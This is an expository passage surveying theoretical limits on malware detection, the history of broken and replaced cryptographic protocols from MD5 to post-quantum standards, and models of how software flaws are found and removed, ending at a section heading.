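Any program might turn up in the slot, including a detector that someone has written for W. Consider the copy that contains this detector. If the detector returns "true" for it, the copy stops and never spreads, so it does not belong to W. If the detector returns "false", the copy spreads and does belong to W. The difference from Cohen's result lies in the order of the two claims, where $A$ is an algorithm and $V$ a virus:

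$$\text{Cohen: } \forall A\ \exists V:\ A \text{ does not detect } V$$

$$\text{Chess and White: } \exists V\ \forall A:\ A \text{ does not detect } V$$

The result also holds under a looser definition of detection, which allows the detector to confuse W with another virus as long as it never flags a program that is not a virus.

W would hardly spread in practice. A particular one-megabyte program has about 1 chance in $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ of turning up in a slot of that size, and most random programs would crash. The error is also mild. Chess and White note that no user would complain if a scanner flagged a program that does not spread but differs only slightly from one that does. They concluded that a buyer can dismiss any claim to detect "all possible viruses known and unknown", and that some viruses cannot be detected without false alarms, even when researchers have a copy.

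### Known viruses of limited length

Real scanners look for known viruses on a known kind of computer, which is easier than detecting every possible virus. If a virus mutates but cannot exceed a certain length, it has a finite number of versions, and a scanner could in principle list them all. Spinellis (2003) showed in *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses Is NP-Complete* that reliably identifying such a virus may take far too long.

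NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one is slow. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists think none exists. A well-known NP-complete problem is satisfiability, which asks whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true.

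Spinellis described a virus that solves a satisfiability problem as it reproduces. Each copy carries the formula, a counter that starts at 0 and a flag that starts as false. Each generation uses the binary digits of the counter as the values of the variables. If they make the formula true, the flag becomes true and stays true in all later copies. The counter then goes up by one. For the formula $(x_0 \vee x_1) \wedge \neg x_0$, meaning "$x_0$ or $x_1$, and not $x_0$", the virus goes through all the possibilities in four generations:

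| Counter | $x_1$ | $x_0$ | Formula | Flag in the next copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | false | false |
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | true | true | false | true |

A copy whose counter has reached 4 and whose flag is true is a genuine descendant of the original virus only if some setting of the variables makes the formula true. A fast and fully reliable detector would therefore solve the satisfiability problem quickly. With 64 variables there are about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ settings, and testing all of them at a billion per second would take more than 580 years.

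The argument shows only that detection is at least as hard as satisfiability in the worst case. Spinellis points out that a scanner could easily avoid this difficulty by ignoring the flag and the counter and reporting any file that contains the rest of the virus. It would catch every version in time proportional to the length of the file, and its only false alarms would be copies that the virus could never have produced.

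He worried more that mutation would leave scanners with very short patterns to search for. He noted that an 18-gigabyte disk full of music files probably contains any given 4-byte pattern. If the data were random, a given 4-byte pattern would appear about four times on such a disk, while a given 10-byte pattern would have about 1 chance in 67 trillion of appearing at all. Programs are far from random, which is partly why signatures of about 10 bytes still caused false alarms.

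### Measuring the variety of disguises

In *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode*, Song, Locasto and colleagues (2007) tried to measure how much disguised code can vary. Shellcode is a short piece of machine code that an attacker inserts into a running program through a flaw. The researchers focused on its decryption routine, typically 30 to 50 bytes long, which is the hardest part to disguise because it has to be executable.

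One study used six existing mutation engines to disguise the same piece of shellcode, 10,000 times each. It measured how widely the resulting routines spread among all possible byte strings and how much any two of them differed, then combined these into a score on which completely random strings get 1. The engines scored between 0.07 and 0.91. The two weakest left large blocks of identical code in every routine. CLET, which scored 0.63, always left the same nine bytes, enough for a signature. The strongest, ADMmutate, left only four constant bytes, too few for a useful signature.

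The researchers then looked for self-modifying code in general, without relying on any one engine. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines its most successful candidates, to search for 10-byte strings that rewrite nearby memory. After several weeks it had found about two million, and the rate of discovery was not falling. Two byte values were unusually common in these strings, but otherwise the byte frequencies looked like random noise.

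Song and colleagues concluded that signatures could not cover such code, because there are $2^{240}$ (about $10^{72}$) possible 30-byte strings. They doubted that a statistical model of malicious code would do better, because the code had no typical profile to learn. An attacker can also add filler bytes to make an attack resemble ordinary traffic. In a simulation, about 200 bytes were enough, although the researchers gave their program the exact traffic profile, which a real attacker would have to estimate.

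The evidence does not fully support the study's claim that self-modifying code fills the space of possible strings. Two million strings are a tiny fraction of the $2^{80}$ (about $10^{24}$) possible 10-byte strings. The search also altered bytes at random, so any byte that did not affect the behaviour would tend to look random. The strings only had to modify nearby memory, which is less than a working decryption routine has to do. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that one byte pattern or frequency profile could cover all such routines.

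The search used another method of detection. The researchers' software ran each string in an emulator and recognised a successful one by which parts of memory it changed. It stopped each test after four seconds because some strings never finished.

### What the proofs leave open

Cohen's theorem shows only that every detector must be wrong about some program, and that program may not exist on any computer. The theorem is therefore a weak reason to question the high accuracy that companies and researchers claim for their detectors, though *The Curious Case of Machine Learning In Malware Detection* (2019) cites it as one. There may be better reasons, including the gap that the same paper reports between published accuracy and accuracy in real use.

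As Evans points out, a program could still be right nearly all the time. *No Perfect Guardrail &amp; No Perfect Guard* (2026), which studies filters for language model output, likewise notes that its impossibility result sets no minimum on the average error. The limit on detecting AI-written text, by contrast, is statistical and does concern error rates.

The proofs assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in theory a simulator could run a program until it either finished or repeated a state, which would show that the program was in an endless loop. This is impractical because even a machine with only 16 kilobytes of memory has $2^{131{,}072}$ possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

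A more practical option for defenders is to accept some errors. Chess and White consider detection acceptable if it catches every version of a virus that can really spread and flags very few of the innocent programs that people actually have. Scanners would also flag an enormous number of possible files that nobody will ever create, but those false alarms do no harm. Defenders can also reduce the harm from the remaining false alarms. Song and colleagues describe a system that sends suspicious network requests to a closely monitored copy of the server. If a request is harmless, the user still gets an answer, only more slowly.

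Cohen's remark that every virus has some check that catches it, and every check has some virus that evades it, also depends on how many errors one accepts. The first half fails for W if the check must be exact, because W has no exact detector. But the code around the slot is the same in every copy, so a scanner that flagged that code would catch them all, along with some copies that would never have spread. The second half fails for a detector that flags everything, since nothing evades it. Similarly, *Phantomware* (2026) shows that no method of disguising malware can guarantee success against every detector, because a detector may flag every working version of a particular program.

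The limits on detection can also help defenders, because some attacks depend on detection too. Cohen discusses a malicious compiler, described by Ken Thompson, that recognises when it is compiling the login program and secretly adds a way in for its author. Cohen suggests rewriting the login program so thoroughly that the compiler could not recognise it in the time available, although this would fail if the attacker could anticipate the new version.

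He used an analogy with evolution to suggest that viruses and defences might coexist in a shifting balance. He expected a fixed set of viruses and defences to survive if neither side changed, but selection favours viruses that are harder to detect and programs that are harder to attack. The proofs are compatible with this idea but do not imply it. They show that a countermove exists, but not how long it takes to find or what resources it requires, and these factors determine whether a contest settles, balances or cycles.

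### Restricting what may run

A defender can also limit what programs can do, which avoids the need to recognise viruses. In November 1983, Cohen tested a virus on a shared Unix computer with the administrators' permission. In each of five attacks it gave him full control of the system within an hour, and in under 30 minutes on average. The virus exploited no flaw and spread when users ran programs that other users had shared.

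Cohen identified three conditions that let a virus spread without limit: users can share information, whoever receives it can pass it on, and the computer can treat any information as a program. Removing the first gives complete protection but means nobody can use anyone else's work. Partial restrictions, such as refusing files that have passed between too many users, are more practical. But tracking exactly where information has been is an NP-complete problem, so systems have to estimate, and cautious estimates block more and more legitimate sharing.

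Modern restrictions mostly control which programs may run and what they may touch. With an allow-list, a computer runs only approved programs, which it can recognise by their fingerprints. Code signing extends this to new programs. The developer attaches a cryptographic signature, which is unrelated to the signatures that virus scanners use, and the computer checks that it comes from an approved developer. Both methods replace an undecidable problem with a simple check. However, whoever approves the programs or developers can be deceived. Attackers can also tamper with software that users already trust, as TeamPCP claimed to have done with Trivy.

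Sandboxes can restrict programs permanently as well as test them. Evans describes a wrapper that makes a program write to a temporary copy of the files, so that it cannot infect the real ones, and nobody has to predict what the program will do. But a program confined in this way cannot save any work, so a useful sandbox has to allow some changes and refuse others. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a monitor could not enforce such a rule perfectly. The rule is difficult to write, because one that stops every program from modifying other programs also stops compilers and software updates.

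Restrictions on programs therefore exclude some useful ones. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states a general version of this limit in its title. Another approach is to restrict the programming language. *Formalization of malware through process calculi* (2009) looks for limited languages in which a detector can always decide whether a program copies itself.

Approved programs can also run unapproved instructions. Cohen noted that someone can write a virus in a language such as BASIC even if nobody can alter the BASIC interpreter. The same applies to an approved spreadsheet program that runs macros from documents. Spinellis adds that flaws in ordinary software can let a document, picture or music file carry executable code. Code signing also requires a seal that is hard to forge and a checking protocol without flaws.

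## How security protocols are broken and replaced

Code signing protects a computer only while nobody else can forge the developer's signature. Secure websites and Wi-Fi networks also depend on unbroken cryptography. Cryptographers publish their designs and expect others to attack them, so nearly every break and replacement has a known date.

Most failed designs have gone through the same stages. A standards body publishes a design, and manufacturers build it into their products. Researchers then find a theoretical weakness, an attack that takes less work than the designers intended but still too much to carry out in practice. They improve the attack until someone carries it out. A replacement appears, either before or after the practical attack. Old and new versions coexist for years because many devices support only the old one, until the standards body withdraws it and software makers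 remove it. A flaw in one company's program is easier to fix because the company can repair it without changing the design.

### From MD5 to SHA-2

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of bits, the digest. Digital signatures usually cover only the digest, which is much quicker to sign than the whole file. This is safe as long as nobody can find a collision, two different files with the same digest. An attacker who can find one can get the victim to sign a harmless file, and the signature will be equally valid for a harmful file with the same digest.

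An attacker looking for a collision can compare each new digest with all the earlier ones, so $N$ files give about $N^2/2$ chances of a match. With a digest of $n$ bits, a collision becomes likely after about $2^{n/2}$ files, far fewer than the $2^n$ possible digests.

Ronald Rivest published the hash function MD5 in 1992. Its digest is 128 bits long, so finding a collision by brute force should take about $2^{64}$ steps. Hans Dobbertin found collisions in one of its components in 1996, and Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found collisions in the full function in 2004. The slides *how we created the first sha1 collision* put the best attack on MD5 at about $2^{16}$ steps, which takes a laptop less than a second.

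In 2008 researchers used MD5 collisions to attack secure websites. A browser trusts a website because a company called a certificate authority has signed a certificate that ties the site's name to its key. The researchers prepared two certificates with the same MD5 digest, an ordinary one for a single website and one that let its holder issue certificates for any website. An authority signed the ordinary certificate, and because the digests matched, its signature was also valid for the other. In 2012, eight years after the first full MD5 collisions, investigators found that an espionage program named Flame had used an MD5 collision to pass as software signed by Microsoft.

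SHA-1, a US federal standard from 1995, has a 160-bit digest, so finding a collision (two inputs with the same digest) by brute force takes about $2^{80}$ steps. By 2005 researchers had an attack that needed $2^{69}$, about 2,000 times faster but still barely feasible (TechCrunch, *Security researchers announce first practical SHA 1 collision attack*, 2017). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) deprecated SHA-1 for new signatures in 2011. In *The first collision for full SHA-1*, Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017) published two files with the same digest, found in about $2^{63}$ steps. TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS* puts the computation at roughly 6,500 years on a processor and 100 years on a graphics card, or about $110,000 at cloud prices.

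SHA-1 was still widely used for certificates and documents in 2017, six years after its deprecation. Stevens and colleagues thought a key reason was that a real collision had seemed out of reach. The first public collision came in 2017, 12 years after the first theoretical break. In December 2022, NIST (2022) announced that it would end the remaining uses by 31 December 2030, almost 14 years after that collision.

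A better algorithm was available throughout the delay. NIST had standardised SHA-2 by 2002, three years before the theoretical break, and in 2015 it published another alternative, SHA-3, chosen in an open competition. Nobody has found a practical attack on either. Some of the delay was reasonable, because certain uses of SHA-1, such as checking that a message comes from someone who holds a shared key, remain safe even when collisions exist. Other uses lingered in systems that few people look at. SIDN's *NIST fully retires the SHA-1 hash function* advises owners of internet domain names to check whether the signatures that protect their address records still depend on SHA-1.

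### From WEP to WPA3

The first protection for Wi-Fi, Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), appeared in 1997. It combined each packet of data with a keystream, a run of random-looking bits that the sender computed from the network's secret key and a 24-bit number. The number was supposed to change with every packet. If two packets $P_1$ and $P_2$ share a keystream $K$, an eavesdropper can combine their encrypted forms so that the keystream cancels out:

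$$(P_1 \oplus K) \oplus (P_2 \oplus K) = P_1 \oplus P_2$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. Applying it to two packets encrypted with the same keystream cancels the keystream and leaves a mixture of the two messages, so anyone who can guess part of one message can read the same part of the other. The keystream repeats whenever the sender reuses a 24-bit number under the same key. There are only about 16.8 million such numbers, and if the sender picks them at random, a repeat is more likely than not after about 4,800 packets, which a busy network sends in seconds.

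In 2001 Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir found a worse flaw. Some of the 24-bit numbers leaked information about the secret key, and the work needed to recover the key grew only in proportion to its length, so lengthening it from 40 to 104 bits helped very little. Other researchers carried out the attack the same year, and by 2007 recovering a key took about a minute.

By then people owned millions of devices with chips built for WEP's cipher. Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA), released in 2003, was a stopgap that many of these devices could receive as a software update. It kept the cipher but gave every packet a fresh key. WPA2 followed in 2004 with a stronger cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which often required new hardware. The body that sets the Wi-Fi standard deprecated WEP that year, though many shops and homes went on using it.

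Until 2017, the only serious attacks on WPA2 relied on guessing weak passwords. Then Vanhoef and Piessens, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, showed how to make a device reuse a keystream. A device that joins a WPA2 network exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. It installs the key when the third message arrives and replies with the fourth. If the reply goes missing, the access point repeats the third message, and vulnerable devices then installed the same key again and reset their packet counters. They encrypted new packets with keystreams they had already used, as in WEP. An attacker could cause this just by blocking the reply. This time manufacturers could fix the fault with a software update that still worked with older equipment, so WPA2 stayed in use.

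WPA3, introduced in 2018, requires a new exchange with the network for each password guess, whereas someone who records a device joining a WPA2 network can test guesses on their own computer for as long as they like. Vanhoef and Eyal Ronen found flaws in WPA3 within a year, and manufacturers again issued updates.

| Design | Published | First sign of weakness | First practical attack | Withdrawal |
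|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 1992 | 1996 | 2004 | 2011, for signatures |
| SHA-1 | 1995 | 2005 | 2017 | 2030 |
| SHA-2 | 2002 | None in the full function | None | In use |
| WEP | 1997 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
| WPA | 2003 | 2008 | 2008, limited | 2012 |
| WPA2 | 2004 | 2017 | 2017, repaired by update | In use |
| WPA3 | 2018 | 2019 | 2019, repaired by update | In use |

### Compatibility and downgrade attacks

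Old protocol versions survive because both ends of a connection have to support the same one. A warehouse that switches off WEP also disconnects any barcode scanner that supports nothing newer, and a website that drops an old protocol loses visitors with old browsers. Most owners therefore support both old and new versions. In a downgrade attack, someone interferes with the start of a connection so that two up-to-date parties use the weak version.

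An outdated security protocol remains a risk while software still accepts it, as happened with the protocol that secures websites. Netscape, which made an early web browser, released Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) 2.0 in 1995 and 3.0 in 1996. The IETF took over the protocol and renamed it Transport Layer Security (TLS), releasing version 1.0 in 1999, 1.1 in 2006, 1.2 in 2008 and 1.3 in 2018. The browser opens each connection by listing the versions and methods it supports, and the server chooses among them. In 2014, many browsers still retried failed connections with an older version, in case a faulty server had rejected the newer one. That year, Google researchers described an attack named POODLE, in which someone who disrupted the first attempts could force both sides to use SSL 3.0, then 18 years old, and steal the data that kept a user logged in. The IETF prohibited SSL 3.0 in 2015, and TLS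 1.0 and 1.1 in 2021.

Further attacks in 2015 exploited encryption that companies had weakened in the 1990s to comply with US export rules, and that many servers still accepted. WPA3 routers have a similar weakness, since they often run a transition mode that also accepts WPA2 devices. Vanhoef and Ronen showed that an attacker could imitate such a network, offer only WPA2, and learn enough from a device's attempt to join to start testing guesses at the network's password.

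TLS 1.3 makes downgrades harder. A server that supports it but settles for an earlier version puts a fixed marker in a value it normally signs, so a TLS 1.3 browser can recognise the interference and disconnect. This protection can still fail if the older version allows connections without such a signature. Only switching off the old version prevents downgrades completely. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which relays a large part of the world's web traffic, is also concerned that downgrades would remain possible in its current change of cryptography if the new methods were added without disabling the old ones.

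### What a longer key costs each side

When a cipher has no shortcut, an attacker can only try every key. A key of $k$ bits has $2^k$ possible values, so at $r$ guesses per second the whole search takes

$$T = \frac{2^k}{r}$$

Each extra bit doubles $T$. At $10^{18}$ guesses a second, the figures are as follows:

| Key length | Time to try every key |
|---|---|
| 56 bits | 0.07 seconds |
| 80 bits | 14 days |
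| 128 bits | about $10^{13}$ years |
| 256 bits | about $4 \times 10^{51}$ years |

The attacker would on average find the key halfway through, but halving the time hardly matters when the full search takes nearly 800 times the age of the universe. AES mixes the data in 14 rounds with a 256-bit key and in 10 with a 128-bit key, so doubling the key length adds about 40% to the defender's computation and multiplies the attacker's search by $2^{128}$.

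The advantage disappears if the attacker has a shortcut whose running time grows slowly with the key length, as happened with WEP. Quantum computers, which use the physics of very small systems to solve some problems much faster, would provide two kinds of shortcut. *Observability for Post-Quantum TLS Readiness* (2026) explains that one of them, Grover's algorithm, gives only a quadratic speed-up against ciphers such as AES, so a search of $2^{128}$ keys would take about $2^{64}$ steps. A 256-bit key restores the original margin, though NIST does not think everyone needs one. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that the agency believes its approved ciphers with 128-bit security already meet the lowest of its five post-quantum categories.

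Shor's algorithm would do far more damage to public-key cryptography, in which each user can publish one key and keep a matching key secret. Websites use public-key methods, chiefly RSA and elliptic curves, to agree on secret keys with strangers and to sign certificates. A sufficiently large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would break these methods, and no practical increase in key length would help much.

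### Whether newer designs last longer

Cryptographers have changed how they choose designs. The Data Encryption Standard, which AES replaced, had a 56-bit key, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found one in 56 hours. By then NIST had called for public proposals for a successor. It received 15 usable designs, cryptographers spent several years attacking them, and NIST adopted a Belgian one as AES in 2001. The best published attack on the full cipher with a 128-bit key is only about four times faster than trying every key. Cryptographers also attack weakened versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin remains. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reported in July 2026 that one of its Claude models had improved such an attack, but full AES was unaffected.

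Newer designs have had less time to fail, so they should be compared with older ones at the same age. Researchers found full collisions in MD5 after 12 years, and SHA-1 had a theoretical break after 10 years and a real collision after 22. SHA-2 and AES are both older than that now and have neither. In ciphers and hash functions, defenders seem to have won, at least against conventional computers.

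Protocols, which combine these algorithms into an exchange of messages, have a weaker record. Mathematicians can often prove that anyone who breaks a protocol could also break one of its components, but the proof covers only what they chose to model. Vanhoef (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, points out that researchers had already proved that WPA2's negotiated key stays secret and that its encryption is sound. Both results still held after his attack. The encryption proof assumed that a packet counter never repeats under the same key, but nobody had proved that a device would install its key only once, and reinstalling the key resets the counter.

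The IETF invited this kind of scrutiny of TLS 1.3 before it fixed the standard, whereas earlier versions had mostly received it afterwards. In 2016 Cremers, Horvat and colleagues modelled a draft in a program that searches all possible sequences of messages, with an attacker free to alter any of them. When they added a planned feature for identifying the user late in the conversation, the program found a way to impersonate that user, and the working group could deal with the problem while the design was still a draft. The analysis missed an attack that Drucker and Gueron published in 2019. In a mode where two machines share a key in advance, an attacker could make one of them talk to itself while it believed it was talking to the other. The proofs had not considered a machine that acts as both client and server. Still, nobody has published an attack that breaks TLS 1.3 in ordinary web browsing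 in the eight years since its release.

Protocols are not retired noticeably faster than they used to be. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) repeats NIST's estimate that past cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years.

### The failure of SIKE

NIST began another open competition in 2016, for public-key methods that would resist quantum computers. One candidate, SIKE, relied for its security on the difficulty of a problem about maps between elliptic curves. It was based on a 2011 protocol, SIDH, and had unusually small keys. On 5 July 2022 NIST advanced it to a fourth round of evaluation.

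Within a month, Castryck and Decru, in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. That is roughly $2^{43}$ steps, whereas the best general attack previously known would have taken about $2^{108}$, by the formula they give. Their attack used extra information that the two parties had to exchange and a 1990s theorem in pure mathematics by Ernst Kani.

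Larger keys did not protect SIKE from the Castryck-Decru attack. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) lists running times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours for the three larger versions. On NIST's scale, the smallest version was rated as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, and the largest as hard as AES with a 256-bit key. Those ratings imply an enormous increase in work from the smallest version to the largest, but the work grew only about twentyfold.

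The competition served its purpose, because researchers broke SIKE before it became a standard. But SIKE had survived three rounds of expert review, and the protocol behind it had gone 11 years without being broken. Years without a break are better evidence that a design is secure when many people know the mathematics needed to attack it, and few cryptographers knew the area that Kani's theorem comes from. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE in real web connections in 2019, but only in a hybrid, which also runs a conventional key exchange and mixes both results into the final key, so an attacker has to break both methods to read the traffic.

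### The post-quantum transition in late 2026

In August 2024 NIST published its first three post-quantum standards: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. The first two depend on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA depends only on hash functions. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report*, NIST chose HQC in 2025 as a backup to ML-KEM, and in May 2026 it moved nine more signature designs into a third round.

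Replacing key agreement is more urgent than replacing signatures, because attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once they have a quantum computer. They can't use a future quantum computer to forge a signature and impersonate a website today. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's timetable, under which the vulnerable methods become deprecated after 2030 and forbidden in federal systems after 2035. An executive order of June 2026 set earlier dates for the government's most sensitive systems, the end of 2030 for key agreement and the end of 2031 for signatures (National Law Review, *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue*).

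Web browsing has moved quickly to post-quantum key agreement. In early 2024 about 2% of Cloudflare's TLS 1.3 connections used it, according to *Study of Post Quantum status of Widely Used Protocols* (2026). Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) put the share at more than half of human-generated traffic by late October 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* gives 73% for December 2026. These figures cover slightly different traffic, but the trend is clear. A few companies make the browsers and relay the pages, so their decisions can change most of the web.

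Post-quantum support is much less common on the servers behind the relays, at 18% according to Tom's Hardware. Haque, Vinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Assessment of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in TLS*, tested 10,000 internet addresses for each of seven services and found support on 9.1% of web servers, below 1% of mail servers, and one of 8,602 remote-desktop servers. About 43% of all connections could not use TLS 1.3, which post-quantum key agreement requires, so the owners of those servers must upgrade to it first. Among organisations with web servers, support reached about 17% in the technology sector and was close to zero in healthcare and utilities.

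The move to post-quantum signatures has hardly begun. *Measuring Post-Quantum TLS Deployment Across UK Internet Sectors* (2026) found hybrid key agreement on many British web servers but no post-quantum signatures in certificates. These signatures are large. According to Tom's Hardware, they bring the data exchanged at the start of a connection to about 15 kilobytes, enough to cause a noticeable delay. Cloudflare plans to use a more compact kind of certificate. In December 2026 it moved its deadline for completing the whole post-quantum transition from 2029 to 2027, citing AI-accelerated research (Cloudflare, 2026).

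On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, produced with unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster than earlier methods, but only at key sizes far beyond those in use. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, judged that the algorithm weakened the mathematics only slightly. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 researchers, called the amount of computation it needs "galactic", and The Tech Portal gives that amount as a number with at least 302 digits.

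According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the panel judged from the result that if engineers scaled the standards up to longer keys in a certain way, resistance to quantum attack would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The panel expected the attack to improve but did not know whether it could ever threaten real keys. It still recommended moving to the new standards, preferably in hybrids that combine different kinds of mathematics. One reason, quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), is that a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer resources.

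Two days later, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their migration (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A US official said the warning concerned a discovery other than Anthropic's (Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). Nobody has said publicly what it was, and some experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

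These events don't yet show that the cycle is speeding up. However, AI could shorten the time researchers need to find a weakness and develop it into a practical attack, while doing much less to speed up the replacement of old scanners, servers and hospital equipment. If replacement continues to take 10 to 20 years, finding weaknesses faster would leave more systems running on broken designs for longer.

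### What a detector lacks

Many cryptographic protocols include a check that closely resembles a detector but is far more accurate than any malware scanner. The sender computes a tag, often 128 bits long, from the message and a secret key, and attaches it. The receiver repeats the computation and rejects any message whose tag does not match. The check accepts every genuine message that arrives intact, so its false-positive rate is zero. With a 128-bit tag, a forger who guesses at random succeeds about once in $2^{128}$ attempts.

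Much of the difference between security protocols and malware detectors comes from the secret key. Designers can publish everything else about a protocol, because the key is random and studying the design reveals nothing about it. If the key leaks, its owner can usually generate another in a moment. A malware detector's secret is its rule, and attackers can guess much of it because it has to follow real differences between harmful and harmless files. Replacing the rule requires fresh examples and another round of testing for false alarms.

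Cryptographers can also define exactly what they are defending. For example, they may require that an attacker without the key cannot tell which of two messages an encrypted text contains. Proofs and automated analysis depend on such a definition. Nobody has one for malware, because whether a program is harmful can depend on who installed it and why. Cohen's definition of a virus is exact, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it meets that definition.

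Protocol designers control the inputs as well. They specify what a valid message looks like, and the receiver can reject one that is wrong by a single bit because honest users all run software that follows the specification. Anti-virus companies don't control how honest developers write their programs, and their scanners must accept whatever those developers write in the future. Making a scanner's rules stricter therefore causes more false alarms, whereas lengthening a protocol's key adds a little computing time.

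Defenders sometimes check a signature instead of judging the content, as with code signing for programs and content credentials for images. However, a criminal who steals the signing key can produce signatures that pass the same check.

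## Finding and fixing software flaws by machine

Repairing a flaw in one program is quicker than replacing a protocol, and the repair lasts. A virus writer, by contrast, can keep disguising the same virus, and the scanner's maker must respond each time. A given version of a program contains a limited number of flaws, so defenders could in principle fix them all, whereas Song and colleagues saw no sign that the supply of disguises was running out.

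Developers keep adding code, and new code brings new flaws. Security researchers call a flaw that attackers can use a vulnerability, the code that takes advantage of it an exploit, and the update that removes it a patch. Some patches are incomplete or break something else, and a patch protects only the computers whose owners install it. Much depends on how quickly attackers write exploits and defenders write patches.

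### The stock of flaws

Suppose that a program contains $N$ flaws, that its developers add $i$ new ones a year, and that defenders remove the existing ones at a yearly rate $r$, as a share of those that remain. The stock then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = i - rN$$

A large stock shrinks, because removals outnumber additions, and a small stock grows. It settles where the two are equal, at $N = i/r$. With 100 new flaws a year, that gives:

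| Removal rate $r$ | Time to remove half of any group of flaws | Stock once settled | Flaws fixed per year once settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.5 years | 500 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 years | 250 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 10 months | 125 | 100 |

The last column is the same in every row. A company that fixes 100 flaws every year may have 125 or 500 left, so the number of fixes is a poor measure of how safe the program is.

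The number of fixes does jump while the stock adjusts. If defenders raised $r$ from 0.2 to 0.8 overnight, they would fix about 306 flaws in the first year, and the stock would fall from 500 to about 294. After three years the stock would be about 159, and the number of fixes would be most of the way back to 100 a year. All of this assumes that $i$ stays constant. If AI helped programmers write twice as much code with the same number of flaws per line, $i$ would rise to 200 and the settled stock at $r = 0.8$ would be 250.

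The model wrongly treats every remaining flaw as equally easy to find. People tend to find the obvious flaws first, so $r$ should fall over time, but a new tool can suddenly make hidden flaws easy to find and raise $r$. The model also leaves out the attacker, who may need only one flaw and so can still succeed after defenders have fixed many. This is one reason why Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe expect growing investment in finding flaws to help attackers first and defenders later.

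### Whether the stock shrinks

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla looked for evidence that finding flaws was leaving fewer of them. He used a public index of flaws run by NIST to study four operating system releases: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. Each release ships with a fixed set of flaws, so $i$ is zero, and people should find fewer each quarter as the release ages. Rescorla found no clear downward trend in any of the four.

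He then sorted 1,391 flaws by the year in which they first appeared. Among flaws from 1997 to 2000, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline in discoveries. When he pooled all the flaws, discoveries fell with age at a pace that would halve the stock of undiscovered flaws in roughly 2.5 to 3.5 years, or an $r$ of about 0.2 to 0.28. He thought this overstated the decline, because programs released near the end of the period had not been around long enough for anyone to find old flaws in them. He could not rule out that people find flaws in a given program at a constant rate, as Barth and colleagues assumed in their model of reactive defence.

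Whelan (2004), replying on a security mailing list, compared Rescorla to a man in a leaking ship who bails for a while, sees that the water has not gone down, and goes to trim the sails instead. The comparison fits a program that keeps growing, where steady repairs may be all that keeps the number of flaws from rising. It fits Rescorla's data less well, because he followed single releases, which gain no new flaws.

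Ozment and Schechter had more precise data in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They used code change records to trace each flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority, to the release that introduced it. Of the 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, 87 were already in the first version they studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and the expected gap between reports grew from about 20 days to about 42. Only one of seven statistical models fitted acceptably. It estimated that 67.6% of the old flaws had been found, which would leave about 40.

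The stock of old flaws shrank, but slowly. Half of the old flaws that people eventually reported had survived for at least 2.6 years. Ozment had estimated a faster decline in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), but he withdrew that estimate in favour of the later one.

Neither study could measure how hard people were looking. Fewer reports may mean fewer flaws or fewer searchers, and a steady number may mean that people are searching harder for fewer remaining flaws. OpenBSD was also close to a best case. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD (263 flaws) and added nine years of the Firefox web browser (1,630 flaws). The number of remaining flaws fell in both because defenders removed them faster than programmers added new ones, but the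 researchers found that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code.

### Programs that find flaws and write the repair

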